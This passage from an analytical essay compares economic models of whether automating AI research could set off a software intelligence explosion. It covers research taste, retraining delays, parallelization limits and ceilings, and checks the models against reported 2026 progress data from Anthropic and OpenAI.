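Chan and colleagues call the proportional relationship they assume between capability and workforce size potentially questionable, and note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. In that case, gains in ability would be worth more than they assumed. They also point out that economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

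### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equations imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a range of tasks, all of which a project needs.

In the model, AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the compute available to run AI workers are fixed.

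Efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. With Tadepalli's central settings, if AI does half of the tasks, research can't exceed about 6 times what people could achieve alone, however efficient AI becomes. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which productivity rises sharply in some tasks and the tasks that don't improve determine the overall pace.

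Greater capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency gains either. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across more tasks. This takes some work off its human researchers, but the total supply of labour stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each kind of improvement has its own returns:

efficiency returns = λη / β

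capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. When the general level of AI technology doubles, efficiency doubles η times (the efficiency exponent) and the share of tasks that only people can do halves μ times (the capability exponent). In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines its long-run course. When σ is high, the remaining human tasks slow research less, so a given μ yields higher capability returns.

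The general level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β directly. Tadepalli therefore rewrites the formulas in terms of growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research staff)

The efficiency formula gives 1.07, the same value as Tadepalli's r for AI software.

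For capability, Tadepalli starts with time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 a year in natural-log units. About 46% of that growth came from better software. The next step is to estimate how much research time goes to tasks of different lengths. In METR's set of test tasks, the work in long tasks thins out in such a way that each doubling of time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. With σ at 0.61 and staff growth of 0.86, also in log units, the capability returns are

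(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research then cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. The limit that the remaining human tasks place on research rises about 11-fold, but research rises that much only if there is enough AI labour.

The high estimate of 3.45 for capability returns depends on limited evidence. Only 15 of the tasks used to calculate the exponent of 1.31 take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the original estimate also falls to about 1.4. With both changes, it falls to 0.5.

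### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with settings drawn from the range of published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations give firmer evidence about which condition is harder to meet, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of them.

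Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we knew each input exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

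The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of efficiency data. Tadepalli's lowest estimate comes from a source that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute. Those improvements produced a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. If they were the only gains that would continue with fixed hardware, efficiency returns would be about 0.1. Epoch AI's best guess, tenfold progress a year, is above the top of Tadepalli's range. Someone who trusts that figure should expect an explosion in well over half of the simulations.

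### Where research taste fits

Tadepalli's model treats choosing research directions as a human-only task until AI can do it. After that, the model treats better taste only as higher efficiency on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

In the AI Futures Model, ten times the taste means ten times the research effort. The gain is much smaller with Tadepalli's σ. Suppose AI does all the research and becomes ten times as good at choosing directions, which makes up a tenth of the tasks. Research output then rises by only about 17%, even after the company moves spare resources to other tasks. Perfect taste could raise it by at most 31%.

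Tadepalli's approach probably undervalues taste. A poor choice of experiment wastes the work of everyone who writes the code and the compute used to run it, so better choices make the other tasks more valuable. Checking a proof or fixing a bug is closer to the separate tasks in the model.

Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers but has no term for experiment compute or the compute that trains new models. Adding experiment compute to the measure of past research input would raise that input's growth from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Holding experiment compute fixed in the future would reduce those returns further.

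The model also never reaches full automation, because some human-only tasks always remain. It suits the period when AI is taking over research, whereas the models by Davidson and Houlden and by Chan and colleagues start after AI has fully taken over research.

### A simpler model of automation

METR's model, by Thomas Kwa, also covers the period before full automation. It combines research taste and engineering into a single share of tasks that AI can do, f. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of the work, the company's staff count as twice as many people. In the report's notation, with L for human labour and C for compute,

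growth rate of S = (L / (1−f))^a × C^ζ × S^(−β)

The exponents a and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute. As effective compute rises, f follows an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it. Kwa assumes that AI already did between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026.

Kwa's model gives extra labour a small effect on research output, using a labour exponent *a* between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, the staff count as 100 times as many people, but this raises research output only 1.6- to 5-fold. Growth in compute adds more to output than growth in labour. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is still 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start.

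Kwa's parameter ranges rule out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. METR attributes this to the S-shaped curve and the lack of a separate term for taste, but the equations allow acceleration for other parameter values. Close to full automation, the human-only share falls in proportion to effective compute raised to a power, v, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(av−β), so progress would accelerate if av were greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, av is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

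Part of the contrast with Tadepalli comes from how quickly AI takes over tasks. In Kwa's model, ten times the effective compute eventually cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6, while Tadepalli's figures imply a factor of about 8. Kwa's estimates come from other forecasting models and asking around, and Tadepalli's come from a small set of unusually tidy tasks, so neither is a reliable guide to how research becomes automated. Kwa also assumes that AI labour is never scarce, which removes the condition that fails most often in Tadepalli's simulations.

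The model is useful for predicting when AI will do nearly all AI research. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and the date falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. The model does not include a superhuman coder, a time-horizon trend or research taste, which shows that a forecast for the 2030s does not depend on these more contested parts of the AI Futures Model.

The model can't predict how long AI would then take to become superintelligent. METR notes that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The model also uses a single number, f, for the share of tasks that are automated, so it can't distinguish a company where AI writes all the code but people choose every experiment from one where AI does most of both. The two companies could have the same f today but very different prospects once the AI's judgement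 improves.

### The tests side by side

| Model | What drives the loop | What resists it | Test for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Better taste, which raises the value of every experiment | Harder ideas | m > β, for taste alone |
| Davidson and Houlden | More AI workers, with better ability converted into extra workers | Harder ideas, duplicated work, fixed experiment compute and limits to software | r > 1 |
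| Chan and colleagues | An AI workforce that grows in proportion to software quality | Harder ideas | λ > β, or r > 1 |
| Tadepalli | AI that can do more tasks and costs less to run | Harder ideas, duplicated work and tasks that only people can do | Efficiency returns > 1 and capability returns > 1 |
| METR | Automation that lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, along with growing compute | Harder ideas and tasks that only people can do | av > β, which the chosen ranges rule out |

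## Allowing for delays and upper limits

A company can pass any of these tests and still see only a slight or brief acceleration. The tests assume that every software improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better, but the company often has to train a new model first, and some research steps can't begin until others finish. The tests also use exponents that hold only for a while, because neither software nor taste can improve forever.

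### The wait for a new model

A better training method does nothing for the AI that discovered it. The company has to train another model with the method, and according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, training runs can take three months or more. If the delay is D, the AI doing research today has the taste that software efficiency allowed at an earlier time, t−D. With coding labour and chips fixed, the growth rate becomes

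growth rate of S ∝ S(t−D)^m × S(t)^(−β)

With a delay, progress still accelerates only if m is greater than β. But the delay lowers the AI's taste more as progress speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research, m is 0.36 and the delay is three months. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8-fold during the delay, and the AI's taste is about 19% lower than it would be without the delay. If progress is ten times as fast, software efficiency rises 316-fold during the delay, and the AI's taste is about an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

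Since August 2026, the AI Futures Model has accounted for this delay by simulating the leading company's training run. The change slowed takeoff somewhat and made very fast takeoffs less likely. The AI Futures Project admits it may have missed other delays of this kind.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect in two ways. The simpler calculation starts from a median case in which software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. The company can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

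The extra doubling of software efficiency that retraining requires matters most in the most explosive cases. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings. In a taste-only singularity with m at 0.36 and β at 0.315, the pace already takes about 22 doublings of efficiency to double, so one more makes little difference.

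Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just taken over all AI research. At that point, software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software efficiency becomes infinite, which stands in for whatever limit would stop its growth in practice.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
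|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three times as long here, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes that the company shortens its training runs as research speeds up, so they are already short by the time AI takes over. In the spreadsheet, research is already ten times as fast but training still takes as long as before. The delay therefore matters more if automation arrives suddenly. Some of the difference may also arise because the version with retraining spends half of its compute on training, leaving only half for research.

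Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. This makes the most extreme forecasts unlikely, but a takeoff could still take only a year or two.

### When the wait can't get any shorter

The spreadsheet can reach infinity because it retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum wait. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite if this time has a minimum. Only a limited number of trips then fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

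In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, the first five take 46.5 months and each one after that takes a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and their speed continues to double monthly.

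Ord finds it particularly likely that the growth rate will rise while AI shortens the loop from human speed to machine speed, then level off. A forecaster who measures b (the ratio of successive doubling times) while training runs are getting shorter could therefore find a value below 1 that doesn't last. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for later reinforcement learning.

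Some improvements avoid most of the wait. A company can give an existing model better tools or instructions, make it cheaper to run, or keep improving it with additional training. More efficient methods also shorten the next full training run. If half of the doublings in software efficiency reached the current AI at once, the AI in the fast-progress example above would have about 35% of the taste it would have without a delay, instead of 13%.

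Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress these quick updates can produce. Ord is sceptical about the fastest loops, which might take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that supports it. These loops involve only a small part of AI development, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Additional training is a more credible way around the delay because it can change the model itself.

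### Work that has to happen in order

The standard equations also assume that a company can always use more researchers. A λ below 1 reduces the gain from each doubling of the workforce, but that gain stays the same percentage however large the workforce gets. The equations therefore imply that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. For example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

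Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. The useful research input is then whichever is smaller:

useful research input = min(research workforce, number of researchers the technology can support)

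AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. One is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. A company also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion settings would have 2^(10 trillion) versions even if each setting had only two possible values.

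The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers would each need something useful to do, and they would have to learn from one another's results. Coordination should be easier for AI than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers, but the number of AI researchers that can usefully work together would still be limited.

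What happens next depends on how quickly that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard results hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

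This condition can be written in terms of r, the returns to research. Suppose the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, while the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to S^q. Once that number is the smaller of the two,

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λq − β)

Progress accelerates only if q exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, q has to exceed 0.93, so coordination has to improve almost as fast as the workforce grows. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, q only has to exceed 0.53. An r barely above 1 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion driven by more workers, even if compute is plentiful.

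Trammell has no numerical estimate of how quickly the limit rises, and says researchers have barely studied it. Past growth in research is little help in estimating it, because he thinks a lack of researchers has usually mattered more than a lack of ways to use them. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence is not enough to predict one, especially its timing. Researchers could study the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. They could then see how many agents can work on the task before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

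### Whether better taste avoids the penalty

Trammell lists better research taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research. Improving taste avoids much of the coordination problem, because a company can improve its AI researchers' judgement without adding more researchers. Better judgement might even reduce duplication by spreading researchers across more promising ideas.

Better taste can reduce the number of experiments a researcher runs, but not the time each one takes. Suppose an improvement requires five experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the result of the one before. Ten times as many researchers would still need five weeks. A researcher with better taste might see that two of the experiments are unnecessary and finish in three weeks. If even a researcher with perfect judgement would need two of them, better taste can speed up this improvement by at most a factor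 of 2.5. Any further gain from taste has to come from finding a more valuable improvement.

The AI Futures Model has no such limit in its formula for research effort. The omission makes little difference when AI is about as good as the best human researcher, but it could matter a lot when AI is far better, because experiments still take as long.

If many copies of the same AI share the same taste, they also share its mistakes and may choose the same experiments. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train AI researchers whose thinking varies more than people's does, but Trammell considers their current lack of variety a severe limitation. Until that changes, multiplying one AI's taste by the number of experiments its copies run probably overstates their research effort.

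### Ceilings on software and taste

Even without delays, acceleration has to end. Chan and colleagues note that r will fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress will come first. A simple way to add a ceiling on software efficiency is

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β) × (1 − S/S_max)

The last factor is close to 1 until software efficiency, S, is near its maximum, S_max. With m at 0.38 and β at 0.315, progress stops accelerating when S reaches about 6% of the maximum, four doublings short of it. A ceiling that takes effect more gradually, like the one in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, would end the acceleration earlier.

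The ceiling may also be well below what physics allows. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be far less efficient than some other kind of AI. An explosion could stall because the available training data lacks necessary information, or because of a limitation in the AI that started it.

Research taste could reach a limit while software efficiency is still rising. Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at tasks whose results a program can't score. Choosing long-term research directions may be such a task, so an AI could keep getting better at writing efficient code without getting much better at deciding what to work on.

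The AI Futures Model therefore limits taste too. As taste approaches the limit, the same increase in effective compute yields a smaller percentage gain, so m falls. The following formula illustrates the effect:

m = m₀ × (1 − taste/ceiling)

Here m₀ is the value of m far below the ceiling. When taste is halfway to the ceiling, m is half of m₀, and it approaches zero as taste gets closer. Acceleration ends when m has fallen to β, which happens when

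taste = ceiling × (1 − β/m₀)

If m₀ is only slightly above β, progress stops accelerating early. With Kokotajlo's m of 0.38 and a β of 0.315, the acceleration ends when taste is only 17% of its maximum. The limits of taste can therefore end a taste-only singularity while AI is still far from reaching them.

### An acceleration that ends

In this example, m₀ is 0.65, roughly the value that would reproduce the fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, and β is still 0.315. AI has just matched the best human researcher, with 4 times the median researcher's taste, and the ceiling on taste is 100 times the median. Coding labour and chips stay fixed, and new methods take effect immediately.

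| Doublings of software efficiency so far | AI's taste | m | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 38 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 79 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 96 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

Progress accelerates for about seven doublings of software efficiency, a gain of almost 150-fold. By then, m has fallen to 0.315 and the pace has peaked at 2.7 times its starting level. Progress then slows, but it stays faster than at the start until software efficiency has doubled nearly 15 times in total, a gain of about 25,000-fold. If software efficiency initially doubles once a month, these doublings take about eight months, compared with almost 15 months at a constant pace.

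The result depends heavily on both m₀ and the ceiling, as the next table shows.

| m₀ | Ceiling on taste | Doublings before acceleration ends | Highest pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 100 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 0.38 | 1,000 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 0.65 | 1,000 | 12 | 8.6 |

With Kokotajlo's m and the lower ceiling, AI meets the condition for a taste-only singularity, but progress never becomes more than about 14% faster than at the start, which someone inside the company might not notice. Knowing that m is above β is therefore not enough to forecast a fast takeoff. A forecaster also needs to know how far above β it is and how much taste can still improve, and nobody has measured the latter.

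In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project says that these limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't have a large effect on the time to superintelligence. The first example shows how this can happen. On its scale, a Superintelligent AI Researcher has 64 times the median researcher's taste, and AI reaches that level after a little more than eight doublings, when progress is still close to its fastest. But AI can reach that level only because the assumed ceiling is higher than 64. If the ceiling were 50, AI would never get there, however long it kept improving its software.

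Retraining would also change the example. If progress starts at one doubling a month, the accelerating phase lasts only about four months. If each training run takes three months, the company could finish just one new model in that time, so the AI would go through most of those seven doublings without the better taste that is supposed to drive them. Acceleration on this scale therefore requires much shorter training runs, or quick updates that improve research taste nearly as much as a new model would.

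## Checking the models against progress in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders unusually detailed information about how fast their models were improving. Progress has sped up on several measures. This could be because research taste is improving faster than research is getting harder, but more chips, more staff or a one-off gain from coding tools would also speed up progress.

### What each explanation predicts

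Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by taste, so the law of motion becomes

growth rate of S = throughput × taste × S^(−β)

If software efficiency rises tenfold, then with the AI Futures Model's β of 0.315, research effort has to double to hold the growth rate steady and rise about fourfold to double it. With a β of 0.6, effort has to rise fourfold to hold the growth rate steady and eightfold to double it. Someone who sees only the growth rate can't tell how much effort rose, or whether the increase came from throughput or taste.

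METR (2026) describes the same problem in a July 2026 note on measuring AI agents. To credit AI with part of the progress, a researcher also has to estimate how much human research and training compute contributed. Measures of output also lag, because a gain becomes visible only once a model is finished.

The explanations predict different paths after the first jump. The table covers a case in which software efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, its growth rate has just doubled, and β is 0.315. In the last two rows, AI already makes every research decision.

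| Explanation | Growth rate now, compared with the old trend | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from coding tools, other inputs growing as before | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Research effort keeps growing twice as fast as before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Taste too weak to sustain acceleration (m = 0.248), other inputs growing as before | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Taste strong enough alone (m = 0.38), other inputs fixed | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

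A one-off gain fades, so another year of data should reveal it. The last two rows are almost identical after a year, though only one describes a taste-only singularity. If the other inputs kept growing in the last row too, its growth rate would reach 7.4 times the old trend within a year. It is therefore hard to tell the two values of m apart without knowing how fast chips, staff and AI labour grew, but easy with that information.

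### The pace at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

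The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 before METR's report. The increase comes from unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Without them, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the trend had otherwise not changed.

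METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out one other explanation for the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it stresses how uncertain that number is. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate.

Training compute also raises scores, and its growth did not accelerate, so software progress must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. If software made up half of progress beforehand, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, it would have had to speed up by a factor of 2.8. If it made up 80%, the factor would be 2.1.

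In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This is good evidence that software efficiency rose quickly, but it doesn't show why. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company can use more chips for experiments without making its final training runs larger.

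Better data may account for some of it too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data sets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, so the split could differ at Anthropic's scale.

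METR had not expected a large acceleration. It reasoned, much as in the arithmetic above, that with diminishing returns and no faster growth in training compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. It found no strong sign of diminishing returns in the internal data. It also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

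Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

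### An earlier speed-up with another cause

The obvious objection is that progress also sped up before AI could have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length.

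In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 change came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, then had one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speedup may be a later instance of the same gain from reasoning training.

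METR partly agrees, saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. But nostalgebraist sees one new slope that has stayed roughly constant. Both accounts can be right only if the gain from reasoning training faded while AI's contribution grew by a similar amount. The redacted evidence may show that this happened, but the public scores fit nostalgebraist's simpler account about as well as METR's.

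An index made from benchmarks also favours tasks with checkable answers, as METR acknowledges. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up on four measures and did not find it on one, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

Naam makes a related point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons implied. The records cover only four months at one company, but they are relevant here because choosing a research direction is more like messy internal work than like a benchmark, so the pace of progress on well-specified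 tasks could double while research taste improved at its old rate.

### The fall in OpenAI's training loss

In November, OpenAI published figures for a different measure, pretraining loss, on a sample of its own code. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, measured before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

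This does not show that software progress has become seven times as fast. Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. Near the floor, a small drop in loss can represent a large gain in ability.

More importantly, loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. The table gives loss and scores on Anthropic's capability index for four OpenAI models. The figures are from Kaplan's post, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家.

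| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the index by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest index score. AI progress was therefore not slow during the years that look slow in OpenAI's data, so those years make a poor baseline for a ratio.

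They were slow for pretraining in particular. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on AI helping with research: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing power at once. A rough calculation shows that this could work. Suppose OpenAI's research would have lowered loss by a steady 0.059 a year, but for two years only 0.022 a year reached its models, and the rest reached them over nine months of 2026. Loss would fall by about 0.16 a year during those months, even though the underlying pace of research hadn't changed.

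OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a similar account. The company's chief scientist attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. There are still doubts about the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have distorted the early slope but could hardly have caused a break in 2026.

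The broader capability indexes also show no matching break. The Swedish site Techkoll (2026) reports that METR researchers have offered a hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long output, so a better base model may not score better after further training. For now, the loss data provide little evidence about m or β. They would provide more if the steep fall continued through 2027, because by then two years of delayed work could no longer explain it.

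### How much faster AI makes researchers

Estimates of uplift differ more than the estimates of pace. Anthropic's staff reckoned that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. By October, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

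METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A METR review (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic for basic details such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering. Greenblatt's own estimate for research labour was about 1.7x.

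People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks from their own lists, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) later collected data on newer tools and found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x.

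Those figures are probably too low. Developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to join a trial that may forbid it, or to submit the tasks where it helps them most. Also, the trial covered ordinary software development and used models much weaker than those Anthropic's researchers were using by October.

Code output gives another estimate of uplift. Anthropic says its contributors merge 8 times as much code a day as before AI. In a METR note (2026), Kwa argues that this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers. The inference from code output to uplift depends on σ, which here measures how easily code can substitute for a researcher's other work. If σ is below about 0.5, researchers want only a little more code even when it is much easier to produce, so an eightfold rise means that coding became at least 23 times as fast, which freed most of the time they used to spend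 on it. If σ is high, coding sped up less, but the extra code is worth more.

The two effects nearly cancel. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is between 2.7 and 2.9 whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. This assumes that a line of merged code is still worth as much as before, so the estimate falls if AI writes eight lines where a person would have written four.

None of these numbers is AI R&D uplift as the models define it, because progress also depends on having chips for experiments. The next table shows the results of putting three of them into the AI Futures Model's throughput formula, with experiment compute held fixed. The middle column treats a more productive researcher as several people, who hinder one another, and the last column treats the researcher as one person working faster.

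| Productivity of research labour | Throughput, as extra people | Throughput, as faster people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Greenblatt) | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 4 (staff, Mythos Preview) | 1.26 | 1.55 |
| 12 (staff polls, October) | 1.49 | 2.10 |

The staff polls and METR's estimate of the pace conflict less than they seem, because even a 12-fold gain in labour only about doubles throughput. Greenblatt's figure of 1.7 corresponds to an increase of 10% to 20%. That is near the overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected for 2026, and well below what METR found.

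Anthropic also tracks the share of its R&D work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If staff moved to the remaining 74% of the work, they would count as 1.35 times as many people in METR's simpler model, and research output would rise by 3% to 11%. This effect is small, but the share has risen quickly. In one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. But the easiest work to hand over goes first, and under "high-level supervision" people still decide what the work is for.

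### What this implies for m and β

Taken at face value, METR's findings are hard to reproduce with the AI Futures Model's settings and better coding alone. The share of the acceleration attributed to AI implies that AI made software progress roughly 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast. At that pace, researchers also reach harder problems sooner, which raises the effort required. If software efficiency grew a hundredfold over the year instead of tenfold, then with β at 0.315, research effort had to end the year at about four times its old trend, whereas the highest multiple in the table is 2.1.

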